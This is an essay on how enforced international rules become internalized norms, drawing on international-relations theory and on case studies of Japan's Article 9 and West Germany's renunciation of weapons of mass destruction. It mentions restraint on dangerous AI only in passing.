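# How enforced international rules become self-sustaining practice, and whether restraint on dangerous AI could

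## What it means for a rule to be internalized, and how to tell

In international relations, internalization is the process by which states and other actors come to keep a rule mainly because they accept it or take it for granted, rather than because others enforce it. Political scientists and lawyers developed the idea in the 1990s, largely to explain why governments obey international rules without a world government to force them to. It matters most for rules that began under duress. After the Second World War, the Allies disarmed Japan and Germany, and Japan and West Germany kept large parts of that settlement as their own policy for decades. The Treaty of Versailles had also disarmed Germany in 1919, after the First World War, but German governments evaded its limits from the start. Restraints on nuclear and chemical weapons came about less through occupation and more through persuasion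 and fear. It is now an open question whether states, companies, researchers and perhaps AI systems themselves could likewise come to hold limits on dangerous AI as their own.

In all these cases, forced and willing obedience look the same while the force lasts. A government that resents a disarmament clause and one that believes in it will both go without tanks while foreign inspectors are in the country. The difference is discovered late, because it shows only after the inspectors leave.

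A norm is a shared standard of how actors of a given kind ought to behave. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) stress the "ought" because it separates a norm from a mere regularity and is why people who break norms feel a need to explain themselves. Compliance is behaviour that matches a rule, whatever the reason for it, while internalization concerns why an actor complies. The three do not always occur together. States sometimes break a norm that nearly everyone, themselves included, still regards as binding, and they sometimes keep a rule that none of them believes in.

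### Three reasons to obey

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd distinguishes three reasons a state might obey a rule: coercion, self-interest and legitimacy. A state may obey because it fears punishment, because it calculates that obeying is to its advantage, or because it thinks it ought to, since it regards the rule or the body behind it as rightful. Coercion and self-interest are similar, since a threatened state also weighs the consequences of its choices. Hurd separates them by their outcomes. Coercion leaves a state worse off than it was before the threat, while a self-interested state does better by complying than by taking any other available option.

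Each motive for obeying a rule should produce different behavior. When states obey because they are coerced, the enforcer has to spend heavily on surveillance, and compliance falls when the enforcer isn't watching. Self-interested states keep recalculating whether to comply, and stop when they find a better option. A state that has accepted the rule obeys out of habit and deliberates only when it considers breaking it.

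On this account, legitimacy works by changing what the state wants. Hurd points out that a state that has internalized a rule sees its interests in terms of that rule, so it feels no conflict when it obeys. It is therefore incoherent to look for proof of a norm's force in a state that has internalized the norm but obeys it against its own interests. An observer has to measure temptation from outside, by asking what a state that had not internalized the rule could have gained by breaking it.

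In Hurd's view, most social structures begin in coercion or self-interest, and some later gain a separate basis in legitimacy. He suggests that perhaps all modern liberal democracies began this way. Once a rule has gained legitimacy, it works differently, whatever its origin. But Hurd also reports a standard finding from research on organizations that coercion breeds resentment, so each use of it makes unforced compliance less likely afterwards. An occupation can therefore begin the process by which a rule becomes legitimate or make that process harder, and Hurd's theory does not predict which will happen.

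Hurd's own test case is the rule that states leave one another's territory alone. If only deterrence protected borders, Canada's would be insecure, since no Canadian defence programme could stop an American invasion. Western Europe's borders, once often fought over, would not be largely undefended, and weak states would often disappear. By Hurd's count, only one recognized state, South Vietnam, disappeared through conquest between 1945 and the time he was writing. This is good evidence against coercion as the general explanation. His case against self-interest as the explanation is weaker, since it rests on the observation that foreign ministries do not keep recalculating whether to respect sovereignty. A ministry that never discusses invading its neighbour may have internalized the rule, or it may think invasion is so clearly against its interests that it has no need to discuss it.

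### How a norm spreads

Hurd's three motives describe a state at one moment. Finnemore and Sikkink describe change over time as a "life cycle" with three stages, each involving different people and motives.

In the first stage, emergence, people or groups called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to adopt a new standard. Henry Dunant, a Genevan businessman, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and campaigned for a treaty to protect the wounded and those who treat them. Military commanders had until then treated captured medical staff as spoils of war, and Dunant and his allies had to convince them that they could spare medical staff and still win. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain why such people campaign without appealing to empathy, altruism or belief in the cause. Norm entrepreneurs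 also need an organization to work from and, eventually, the support of governments.

The second stage, the cascade, begins once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Others then follow quickly, often without pressure from a domestic movement. Their motives are more social than moral. Governments want to belong, and they want to look legitimate abroad, partly because their citizens judge them by what other countries think. Leaders also want to think well of themselves. States that have already adopted the norm appeal to these desires with praise and criticism, sometimes backed by material rewards or sanctions. International organizations and campaign networks add to the pressure.

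Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, which fits both women's suffrage (twenty states by 1930) and the landmine ban (about sixty by May 1997). They offer this as a tentative hypothesis, and say that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when they will. Which states adopt the norm also matters. Some are critical because the norm would achieve little without them, such as landmine producers in the case of a landmine ban. Others are critical because of their moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela.

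Internalization is the last stage, when states take the norm for granted and no longer argue about it publicly. Few people now debate whether slavery is useful, for example. At this stage, routine professional training and repetition carry the norm. Training teaches doctors, soldiers and lawyers to value certain things above others, and they take those values into the ministries that employ them. On repetition, Finnemore and Sikkink borrow from older work on European integration, which held that officials who cooperate for years on technical tasks come to trust one another, and that this trust eventually changes how they see themselves. Many norms never gain enough support to reach this stage. The temperance campaign failed even though it involved many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage.

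Finnemore and Sikkink's model begins with persuasion, so it does not fully explain imposed rules. In Germany after 1919 and Japan after 1945, the rule came first, and the persuasion, if any, came later from within the country. They do describe one mechanism that can work in that order. Domestic groups in a minority often use an international norm to strengthen their position against their own government, and they could use a rule written by foreigners in the same way.

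### How a rule gets into domestic law

Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who later became the State Department's legal adviser, gave a more detailed account of the domestic side in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997). He describes a repeating cycle that he calls transnational legal process. First, someone such as a government, a campaign group or a private litigant challenges a state's conduct. A court, a legislature or an international body then has to interpret the rule that applies. The state incorporates that interpretation into its own system through a statute, a judgment or a standing instruction to officials, and the next dispute starts from that interpretation. After enough rounds, breaking the international rule means breaking domestic law and disrupting the routines of people whose job is to follow it. Koh expects the repetition to change the state's view of its interests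 as well.

One of Koh's examples is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading that would have allowed tests of space-based defences. Senators and former negotiators fought it, and in 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the original reading. Koh sees this as the process pulling a powerful state back to its commitment. In 2002, however, the United States left the treaty altogether, giving the notice its exit clause required. The episode suggests that a state can internalize the procedures for handling a treaty without internalizing the treaty's purpose. Officials seem to have absorbed a duty to read treaties honestly and leave them lawfully, but not the restraint on missile defence that this treaty was meant to secure.

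### The rationalist objection

Many scholars doubt that any of this is needed to explain why states comply, arguing that they do so while it serves their interests. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement. But they argued that states choose which treaties to join and what to put in them, and often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A landlocked country, for example, could comply perfectly with a ban on submarines without changing its behaviour. High compliance therefore cannot show that a norm has changed anyone's behaviour, or that states would comply without enforcement if a treaty required more of them.

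The objection extends beyond treaty statistics. Koh's account and the norm life cycle both rely heavily on habit, but neither explains much about how an official's habit becomes a state's, or how strong that habit is when obeying the rule becomes burdensome. Their examples tend to be cases where the norm took hold. A rationalist can explain most of them by reputation, trade or fear of reprisal, and that explanation is hard to refute because the observed behaviour is the same either way.

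Hurd concedes this last point but applies it to the rationalists as well. One can always explain a state's action as if it came from self-interest, but that does not make self-interest the default that others have to disprove. The claim that a state obeyed out of calculation is also a claim about its motives, and needs the same kind of evidence. This seems right, and it means neither side starts with an advantage. The rationalists have still established which cases count, because compliance with a rule that requires no sacrifice cannot show whether its followers have internalized it.

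### Norms that people go on disputing

Some scholars who believe in norms also criticize the life cycle, because they think it ends too neatly. García Iommi (2020), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, objects to the idea of a last stage in which argument has stopped and compliance is almost automatic. Her main case is the prohibition of torture. She draws on the political scientist Antje Wiener's theory of contestation, which treats open dispute over norms as normal. On her definition, actors have internalized a norm when it has formal validity in law, social recognition within the group, and cultural validation among the people it concerns, even if they still argue about it. She also adds a fourth stage, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or gives way to another. The drawback of her definition is that a state can count as having internalized a ban that it sometimes breaks,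 but it also means that a dispute over a norm doesn't prove the norm is disappearing.

Some disputes do destroy norms, though. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) tries to identify which ones by distinguishing disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid at all. This is the most useful distinction in this literature for interpreting actual cases. Disputes over application are routine and often make a norm more precise. For example, in 2005 the members of the United Nations agreed that states have a responsibility to protect their populations from genocide and similar crimes, and that other states should step in when a government massively fails to do so. When a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008 and the junta refused foreign help, France's foreign minister invoked this responsibility. Other governments rejected his interpretation, though nobody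 questioned the responsibility itself, and the argument made it clear that the norm does not generally cover natural disasters.

By contrast, some countries complied with the ban on commercial whaling without internalizing it. The International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium in 1982, and by the end of the decade no country was hunting whales commercially. US law allowed the government to punish countries that defied the commission, and it had threatened Japan, the Soviet Union and others with this, but many observers saw the halt as a sign of a new norm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann trace how the argument then moved from the terms of the ban to whether there should be one. Norway, which had never withdrawn its formal objection, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan did the same after leaving the commission in 2019. Both said openly that hunting whales was legitimate, though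 in 1989 their compliance had looked just like that of countries that had come to find whaling repugnant.

### Four tests

Hurd considers several ways to detect legitimacy, including compliance rates, the excuses states make and the support a rule has from allies, and finds none of them conclusive. Four questions drawn from these debates are still worth asking about any case, though each has a different blind spot.

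1. What happens when the enforcer leaves? If coercion was holding the rule up, compliance should drop soon after the troops, inspectors or sanctions go. This is the cleanest test of the four and the one history runs least often, because enforcers seldom leave completely. An occupier may turn into an ally with bases in the country and a veto in practice. And a state that goes on complying may simply have found that the rule suits it.

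2. What happens under strong temptation? This is the answer to Downs and his co-authors. It needs a moment when a state had the means to break the rule and something substantial to gain, such as a war it was losing or a rival that was arming. If the state held back, the next thing to find out is whether its leaders weighed the breach and judged it too costly, which points to self-interest, or never seriously considered it. Only internal records can settle that, and governments tend to release them decades late.

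3. Who inside the country defends the rule? Hurd takes from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe the idea that an institution is legitimate when other centres of power come to its aid, as when an army declares its loyalty to the constitution during a crisis. For an international rule the defenders might be courts, opposition parties, voters, or the officers and scientists whom the rule restrains. If the only people who object to a breach are foreigners, the rule has not taken hold at home. Defenders can have motives of their own, of course. A finance ministry may love a disarmament clause for the money it saves.

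4. Do those who break the rule deny it, excuse it or openly defend it? Denials and excuses both concede that the rule stands. For Deitelhoff and Zimmermann a norm is stable while the states it binds still call a breach a breach, and compliance stays fairly high; it erodes when breaches become common and the word drops out of use. What others do about the breach counts as well. Lesch, in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, argues that violations can even develop a norm, because courts, commissions of inquiry and expert committees have to rule on them and in doing so settle what it means. The weakness here is that lying is cheap. A government that hides a forbidden weapons programme may be ashamed of it, or may only be afraid of getting caught.

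## Japan: Article 9 and the renunciation of war

Article 9 of Japan's constitution is the best-known case of a rule that victors wrote and the defeated country kept. Officials of the American-led occupation drafted it in about a week in February 1946. The occupation ended in 1952, and Japan has still not amended the constitution, but Japanese governments have greatly changed their interpretation of what Article 9 permits.

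General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, at first left the drafting to the Japanese government. A committee under the minister Joji Matsumoto proposed only light edits to the imperial constitution of 1889, so MacArthur turned to his own staff. On 4 February he gave 25 people seven days to write a new draft and a short note of what to include, according to *World Weekly* (2026) from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News. Under the note's terms, Japan would give up war even in self-defence and never again have an army, navy or air force. Charles Kades, the lawyer who led the drafting, left out the ban on war in self-defence because he thought it unrealistic to deny any country the right to protect itself. Historians still dispute whose idea the clause was, and the historian Simon Avenell calls its origins ambiguous in the ANU Japan Institute's *Defining a ‘normal’ country* (2026).

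In the first paragraph of Article 9, the Japanese people renounce war, and the threat or use of force, as a means of settling international disputes. Many states had made a similar commitment in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928. The second paragraph is unusual because it bars Japan from ever maintaining land, sea or air forces or "other war potential", and denies the state the right of belligerency, the legal rights of a country at war.

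In the summer of 1946 a committee of the Diet, Japan's parliament, led by Hitoshi Ashida, added a phrase that ties the ban on forces to "the aim of the preceding paragraph". If that aim is only to stop Japan settling disputes by force, forces kept for self-defence might be lawful. The conference paper *The Reality of the Utopian Constitution* traces the later acceptance of a Japanese military to this change. Nobody in government offered this reading at the time. Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida told the Diet that most modern wars had begun in the name of self-defence, while Sanzo Nosaka, a Communist, argued that Japan should keep the right to fight a defensive war. The lower house passed the constitution by 421 votes to 8.

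The public also seems to have approved. In May 1946 the Mainichi newspaper reported that 70 percent of the 2,000 people it polled thought the renunciation of war necessary and 28 percent did not. But the paper had picked them from the educated classes, and occupation censors barred the press from reporting that Americans had written the draft. The Diplomat (2022) points out that many Japanese shared MacArthur's aims, but a poll taken under censorship is weak evidence of how many.

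### Keeping the clause while building an army

The Americans soon regretted Article 9. When the Korean War broke out in 1950, they pressed Japan to set up a National Police Reserve, which in 1954 became the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), an army, navy and air force in all but name. Richard Nixon publicly called the article a mistake. Japan is therefore an odd test of what happens when an enforcer leaves, because the United States instead turned against the rule it had enforced. From 1950 onwards it mostly wanted Japan to do more militarily, so American coercion cannot be why the clause survived. American protection may be why, since it made the clause easier to keep.

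Popular conviction does not explain how Article 9 survived its first years either. *Where do norms come from* (Miyashita 2006) reports that in polls from the early 1950s, more Japanese favoured rearmament than opposed it, and more wanted to revise the constitution than to preserve it. Only a minority ever supported a Japanese nuclear weapon, but that minority was more than twice as large in 1955 as in 1981. Article 9 survived this period because its opponents lacked the votes to change it. An amendment needs two-thirds of each house and then a majority in a referendum, and from the mid-1950s the Socialists and their allies held just over a third of the seats.

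The government therefore needed a legal argument for the forces it was building. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, a small office of government lawyers who vet bills and advise the cabinet on the constitution, provided one. The Bureau argued that every sovereign state has a right to defend itself, that Article 9 does not take this right away, and that the right is useless without the means to exercise it. It concluded that forces limited to the minimum necessary for self-defence are not "war potential", so the article's second paragraph does not forbid them.

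The same argument ruled out intercontinental missiles, long-range bombers and sending troops abroad to fight, because these went beyond the minimum. In 1972 the government also ruled out collective self-defence, which means fighting for an ally when Japan is not under attack. The Supreme Court held in 1959 that Japan has a right of self-defence, but it has never ruled on whether the SDF is constitutional, so the bureau's opinions served as the working law for decades.

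In 1960 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi, who had served in the wartime cabinet, forced a revised security treaty with the United States through the Diet. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and Kishi and his cabinet had to resign. His Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) then turned to economic growth and largely left constitutional revision alone for decades.

Later cabinets added more limits. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told the Diet that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or let them into the country, and the Diet endorsed these three non-nuclear principles in 1971. Sato also restricted arms exports, and in 1976 the government of Takeo Miki widened the restriction into a near-total ban and capped defence spending at about 1 percent of national output. These limits were cabinet policy and not part of the constitution, so a later cabinet could drop them without a referendum,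 as Yasuhiro Nakasone's did with the spending cap in 1987.

### Loosening without amendment

The Gulf War of 1990–91 put the first big strain on Article 9. The United States asked for more than money, and Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu tried to send personnel, but political and public opposition blocked him. Japan paid 13 billion dollars and sent minesweepers once the fighting was over, which other countries derided as "chequebook diplomacy". In 1992 the Diet let the SDF join United Nations peacekeeping, under tight conditions.

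Shinzo Abe, who returned as prime minister in 2012, wanted to amend Article 9 but could not get the support, so he changed its interpretation instead. In 2013 he broke with custom by appointing a diplomat from outside the Cabinet Legislation Bureau to head it, and in July 2014 his cabinet declared that Japan could use force to help an ally under attack if Japan's own survival was at stake. The Diet wrote this into law in 2015 despite opposition at home. Three constitutional scholars, one of them invited by the LDP, had told a Diet commission that the bills were unconstitutional, and the demonstrations against the bills were among the largest in decades.

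In its national security strategy of December 2022, Japan planned to acquire missiles that can hit bases in an enemy's territory, which the government calls a counterstrike capability, and to raise defence-related spending to 2 percent of GDP by 2027. The 9DASHLINE article *Tokyo does not need constitutional reform to bolster defence* describes this as a fundamental shift that is still arguably within the constitution. Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since October 2025, brought the spending target forward. In April 2026 her cabinet made it possible to export lethal weapons.

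Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid. The distinction fits this history because every government since 1954 has claimed to be applying Article 9. That preserved the norm, but its application has stretched so far that a country whose constitution forbids it to maintain an air force now flies stealth fighters. In an April 2026 Asahi newspaper survey of 1,827 voters, which Financial News reported in *Japan Accelerates Toward a 'Country Able to Wage War'* (2026), 83 percent agreed that the pacifist premise of the constitution was being shaken.

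### Culture, alliance, or fear of other people's wars

Political scientists have long disagreed about why Japan held back militarily for so long. Peter Katzenstein, in *Cultural Norms and National Security* (1996), and Thomas Berger, in *Cultures of Antimilitarism* (1998), argued for a cultural explanation. Antimilitarism here means distrust of armed force, and of one's own military, as a tool of policy.

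Berger's chapter *Norms, Identity, and National Security in Germany and Japan* (1996) argues that Japan's restraint took hold through politics as well as defeat. Defeat discredited the army and for a few years made attitudes to force unusually malleable. In his view that was not enough, since Germany was just as weary of war after 1918 and did not stay that way. The political fight that followed was decisive. The left wanted a neutral "peace nation" and the far right wanted full rearmament, and neither could impose its view. Yoshida's compromise combined an alliance with the United States, a small and closely supervised military, and an image of Japan as a "merchant nation" with more important priorities than arming. At first everyone knew this was a bargain, and many hoped to undo it. But rules such as the two-thirds requirement for constitutional amendments made it hard to reverse, politicians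 had to keep defending it in public, and a later generation grew up taking those defences for granted.

Berger also says he would be wrong about culture's influence if a government made a major change that violated these beliefs and met no resistance in the form of demonstrations, political confrontations or fallen cabinets. He predicted that attitudes would change quickly only after a severe shock, such as an attack on Japanese cities, or a collapse of the American alliance combined with new threats.

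Miyashita objects that the cultural account never explains where the norm came from or why it lasted. If memories of the war had produced pacifism, it should have been strongest in the early 1950s and then faded, but polls showed the opposite. He thinks perceived safety explains the polls better. Support for rearmament rose with the Korean War and declined after the SDF was created and the fighting stopped. Those who wanted a bigger SDF outnumbered those who wanted a smaller one in the late 1960s and again around 1980, when the Japanese doubted American protection. In his view, the long peace under that protection did more than the defeat to keep Japan pacifist.

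Miyashita also cites the Socialist Party, which for decades had called the SDF unconstitutional and wanted the American alliance abolished. In 1994 it entered a coalition with the LDP, its leader Tomiichi Murayama became prime minister, and within weeks he accepted both. Back in opposition, the party called for the end of the alliance again in 2001. Komeito, a party with Buddhist backing, also gave up much of its pacifism after joining the government. Miyashita concludes that the further a party was from power, the more pacifist it could be.

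The timing of the polls is stronger evidence against a simple war-memory theory than against Berger's. He describes a bargain that hardened into a belief after 1960, although he also writes of a "powerful popular mood of antimilitarism" in the 1950s, which the early polls do not support. The party histories are evidence about politicians, and Murayama's conversion shows how little some of them had internalized the norm.

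Jennifer Lind doubted that Japan had shown much restraint. Her 2004 article *Pacifism or Passing the Buck?* looked at Japan's total military spending, where others had used spending as a share of GDP, and by that measure Japan was already among the leading military powers. She argued that it left the rest of its defense to the United States because it could. Her argument resembles the objection by Downs and his colleagues that compliance proves little when the rule demands no sacrifice.

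The Gulf War is the best evidence against that view. Berger points out that a calculating free rider would have sent a token force, because a few ships were an easy way to keep the Americans committed. Japan's leaders understood this and wanted to send one, but domestic opposition stopped them. Japan's decision not to build nuclear weapons is less clear evidence. Officials privately reviewed the option in the late 1960s, soon after China tested its first bombs, and rejected it partly because they feared setting off a regional arms race. Berger believes the prospect of political damage at home was decisive, but a government that studies an option and rejects it because of the likely consequences is behaving much as a rationalist would expect.

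The Japanese may have been less opposed to force than afraid of being dragged into American wars. *Explaining Japanese Antimilitarism* (Izumikawa, 2010) treats this fear of entrapment as one of three sources of Japanese restraint, along with pacifism and what it calls antitraditionalism, roughly a suspicion that the conservatives who wanted a stronger military also wanted to restore the prewar order. Pacifism and fear of entrapment would both lead people to oppose sending troops abroad, so the Gulf War is not evidence for one over the other. But a pacifist should dislike a larger military even for defence at home, while someone who only fears entrapment may welcome one as long as it stays in Japan.

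### The amendment push of 2026

On 8 February 2026 the LDP alone won two-thirds of the lower house, so opposition parties there can no longer block an amendment. Its October 2025 coalition agreement with the Japan Innovation Party had already committed both parties to amending Article 9. In April Takaichi told her party that she wanted a proposal "in sight" by its next convention, now due in February 2027.

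The coalition lacks even a simple majority in the upper house, let alone the two-thirds needed for an amendment, and the next upper house election is not due until 2028. The two coalition parties also want different amendments, as Japan Today explains in *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026). The LDP would keep both paragraphs of Article 9 and add an article that mentions the SDF, which would settle how the norm applies. The Japan Innovation Party would abolish half of the norm by deleting the second paragraph, and would establish a national defence force. By November the Diet's constitutional commissions had made no notable progress even on a less divisive amendment about emergency powers.

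Public opinion is harder to summarize because the results depend heavily on the question asked. The most detailed source is an annual face-to-face survey with 1,172 respondents, which Jiji Press published as *Majority in Japan Backs Constitutional Amendments* (2026). The Yomiuri and Asahi newspapers ran polls for Constitution Day in May, and a blog post, *People Don’t Want Immediate Constitutional Amendment* (2026), collects their results. Financial News (2026) reported a Yomiuri telephone poll on sending forces abroad, and Unseen Japan's *64% Say No to Constitutional Revision for SDF Hormuz Deployment* covers a Kyodo News poll on the same subject.

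| Question put to the public in 2026 | Pollster | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the constitution? | Jiji, May | 53% | 27% |
| Amend Article 9? | Jiji, May | 42% | 39% |
| Change paragraph 2 (no armed forces)? | Yomiuri, for May | 47% | 48% |
| Change paragraph 1 (no war)? | Yomiuri, for May | not given | 80% |
| Speed up the amendment? | Asahi, for May | 33% | 62% |
| Revise the constitution to send the SDF to the Strait of Hormuz? | Kyodo, April | 30% | 64% |
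| Send Japanese naval forces to the Middle East? | Yomiuri, March | 24% | 67% |

Opinion is moving towards amendment. In Jiji's survey a year earlier, only 36 percent wanted to amend Article 9 and 41 percent wanted to leave it alone. In 2016, at least half of respondents in each of the three major newspaper polls opposed any revision of the constitution (Council on Foreign Relations [CFR], 2016). However, Yomiuri's results for the individual paragraphs of Article 9 have hardly changed, and Asia Business Daily reports almost the same figures for 2025.

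Support for adding the SDF to Article 9 is much higher among lawmakers than among voters. Three days after the election, Kyodo asked 465 people about the change, and 81 percent of the 403 who replied were in favour. Those polled were almost certainly the new members of the lower house, which has exactly 465 seats, although The Standard described them as members of the public in *More than 80pc in Japan back enshrining Self Defense Forces in constitution*.

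Most voters agree with the government on defence itself. In a joint survey by The Yomiuri Shimbun and a foreign-policy institute, *74% of Japanese want stronger defence* (2026), about three-quarters wanted Japan to be better armed. In a government survey reported by Jiji Press in *Record 45 pct in Japan Want SDF Enhancement* (2026), a record 45 percent wanted to strengthen the SDF, 50 percent were content with its current size and 2 percent wanted it cut. Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan’s Constitution for a New Era*, calls it a paradox that voters support the buildup but disagree with the ruling party on the need to amend Article 9. He favours amending it so that the text matches the practice again.

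Voters may see no need for an amendment, since seventy years of reinterpretation have given Japan a capable military without one and they lose nothing by refusing. Many also value the article itself. Among Jiji poll respondents who wanted it left alone, 64 percent said it had contributed greatly to postwar peace, and 42 percent called it a check on militarization. More than 50,000 people rallied for it in Tokyo on Constitution Day, according to The Independent's *Thousands protest revision of Article 9 in Japan’s 1947 constitution* (2026).

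The Japanese support Article 9's two paragraphs to different degrees, which helps show what they have internalized. Four in five would keep the first, which renounces war, but the public is evenly divided on the second, which bans armed forces. Two-thirds oppose sending the navy to the Middle East. This pattern fits a fear of entrapment in an ally's war better than it fits pacifism. The evidence for Berger's theory is mixed. The laws of 2015 met the resistance it requires, but Japan has doubled its defence spending even though neither of the shocks he named has occurred. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2026) found the absence of dispute over defence policy in the February 2026 election striking.

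In March, President Donald Trump asked Japan to help secure the Strait of Hormuz during the conflict with Iran. Prime Minister Takaichi told him at the White House that Article 9, which the United States had originally written, limited what she could send. She had campaigned for years to change the clause and may not believe in it, but most of her voters opposed the mission, and citing the constitution let her refuse an ally without a quarrel. Yoshida had used Article 9 in much the same way against American demands in the 1950s. A rule that is useful in this way can last a long time, even among leaders who have never accepted it.

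The three non-nuclear principles have less protection, since the cabinet can change them on its own. In October Takaichi told the Diet that her government still upheld them but that there was "room for discussion" about their wording in the security documents it is revising. Her defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, has said repeatedly since July that Japan should discuss nuclear policy "without taboo", according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), citing the Nikkei newspaper. By early November, a leading option was to keep all three principles on paper but let nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency, according to Kyodo's sources, whose account was relayed in Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026). The government is also considering removing the principles from the preamble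 to its arms export rules, which has raised doubts even inside the ruling party, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). The government plans to settle the new strategy by the end of December 2026.

The ban on letting nuclear weapons into Japan was always the weakest of the country's three non-nuclear principles. In 2010 a panel appointed by the foreign minister confirmed that Cold War governments had tacitly allowed American ships to bring nuclear weapons into Japanese ports. Those governments denied it for decades, which showed that they expected the public to regard it as a breach. The option now before the cabinet would instead put the exception in a published strategy.

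## West Germany: giving up weapons of mass destruction and becoming a civilian power

West Germany made its main renunciation of weapons in order to get an army, whereas Japan had renounced armed forces and later built them anyway. On 3 October 1954, at a conference of nine Western governments in London, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that the Federal Republic would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons in its territory.

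After the Korean War broke out in 1950, the United States wanted German soldiers to help defend Western Europe. France, which German armies had invaded three times since 1870, wanted them only inside a joint European army, but in August 1954 the French parliament voted that plan down. The US State Department's *Events leading to membership of Italy and the Federal Republic of Germany* documents how, within two months, the Western governments agreed to restore West Germany's sovereignty and admit it to NATO and the Brussels Treaty, a West European defence pact. West Germany's commitments in return included Adenauer's declaration.

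When a member of the British parliament asked what representations had led to the declaration, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden answered "None" and called it a voluntary act (Hansard, 1954). Adenauer seems to have offered it himself, but he knew that France was unlikely to accept a German army without a commitment of this kind. By Hurd's definition, he acted from self-interest rather than coercion, because the bargain left West Germany better off than before.

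The declaration also left West Germany free to buy such weapons, own them, or help another country make them elsewhere. Its text, in GHDI's *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), covers only manufacture, and only "in its territory". The editors' abstract describes a renunciation of "development, production, and use", which is much more than Adenauer promised.

Adenauer also accepted limits on guided missiles, larger warships and strategic bombers. The Brussels Treaty powers could lift these limits by a two-thirds vote if West Germany asked and NATO's supreme commander recommended it, and by the mid-1980s they had lifted them all. The ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons had no such procedure, but Adenauer thought it might lapse. In his memoirs he recalled the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, telling him that the promise held only while circumstances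 stayed the same.

### Keeping the nuclear option open

In 1956 the American press reported a Pentagon plan to cut troop numbers and rely more on nuclear weapons, and Adenauer told his cabinet that Germany could not remain a nuclear protectorate. In November 1957 the defence ministers of France, Italy and West Germany secretly agreed to develop weapons together, including nuclear ones, and the following April they settled how to share the cost of a uranium enrichment plant in France. The work would have taken place in France, so it would have complied with the letter of the 1954 declaration. Charles de Gaulle, who wanted a French bomb, ended the nuclear part of the project soon after he returned to power in June 1958. The German government had shown no sign of backing out.

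Meanwhile, the Bundestag, the West German parliament, voted in March 1958 to equip the new armed forces, the Bundeswehr, with "the most modern weapons" within NATO, which was widely understood to mean nuclear-capable weapons. West German units received missiles and aircraft that could deliver nuclear warheads, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. This arrangement, which NATO calls nuclear sharing, still exists.

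Opposition was large and well organized. In April 1957 eighteen leading physicists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, declared that they would take no part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. After the vote, the Social Democrats and the trade unions led a campaign called "Fight Atomic Death", which drew well over 100,000 people to a rally in Hamburg. The opposition was motivated partly by guilt about the Nazi past. Many West Germans were also afraid, because NATO manoeuvres had made it clear that a nuclear war in Europe would be fought on German soil and kill hundreds of thousands of people.

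The campaign failed. The Federal Constitutional Court stopped the local referendums that the Social Democrats had planned, and in July 1958 Adenauer's party won an absolute majority in the most populous state, North Rhine-Westphalia. The Social Democrats concluded that they could not win national power this way, and in 1960 they accepted NATO membership. In the late 1950s, some scientists, trade unionists and church members defended the anti-nuclear norm, but the government did not share it, and most voters did not punish the government for that.

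The dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ten years later was a harder test, because it closed the gaps that Adenauer had left. States that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them by any route. Adenauer, by then retired, compared the treaty to a Morgenthau Plan squared, after the wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its industry. Franz Josef Strauss, who had negotiated the secret agreement of 1957 as defence minister, called it a new Versailles. Critics also worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets and that the treaty would rule out a future European nuclear force. The coalition of Christian and Social Democrats that governed until 1969 could not agree to sign. Willy Brandt, the Federal Republic's first Social Democratic chancellor, signed in November 1969, weeks after taking office, but West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975.

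The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argued in a 2015 article that American coercion explains much of this outcome, because Washington signaled to Bonn that American troops and protection depended on West Germany staying non-nuclear. The documents do show such pressure, but it does not explain the timing of the signature very well, because Brandt himself wanted the treaty as part of a reconciliation with the Soviet bloc.

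### From a chancellor's promise to criminal law

The legal basis for restraint is older than the declaration. Under Article 26 of the Basic Law, the 1949 constitution, acts intended to disturb peaceful relations between nations, especially preparations for a war of aggression, are unconstitutional. The article also requires a federal licence to make, transport or sell weapons of war. The War Weapons Control Act of 1961 set out how that licensing works.

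Parliament greatly tightened the act in 1990, after journalists and foreign governments revealed that West German companies had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant and supplied Iraq's chemical weapons programme. These exports embarrassed a government that had renounced such weapons, and its 1954 promise had not covered what private firms did abroad. The amended act makes it a crime to develop, produce, trade or acquire nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so, and it also applies to Germans abroad. It exempts nuclear weapons under the control of NATO members, because nuclear sharing would otherwise be illegal.

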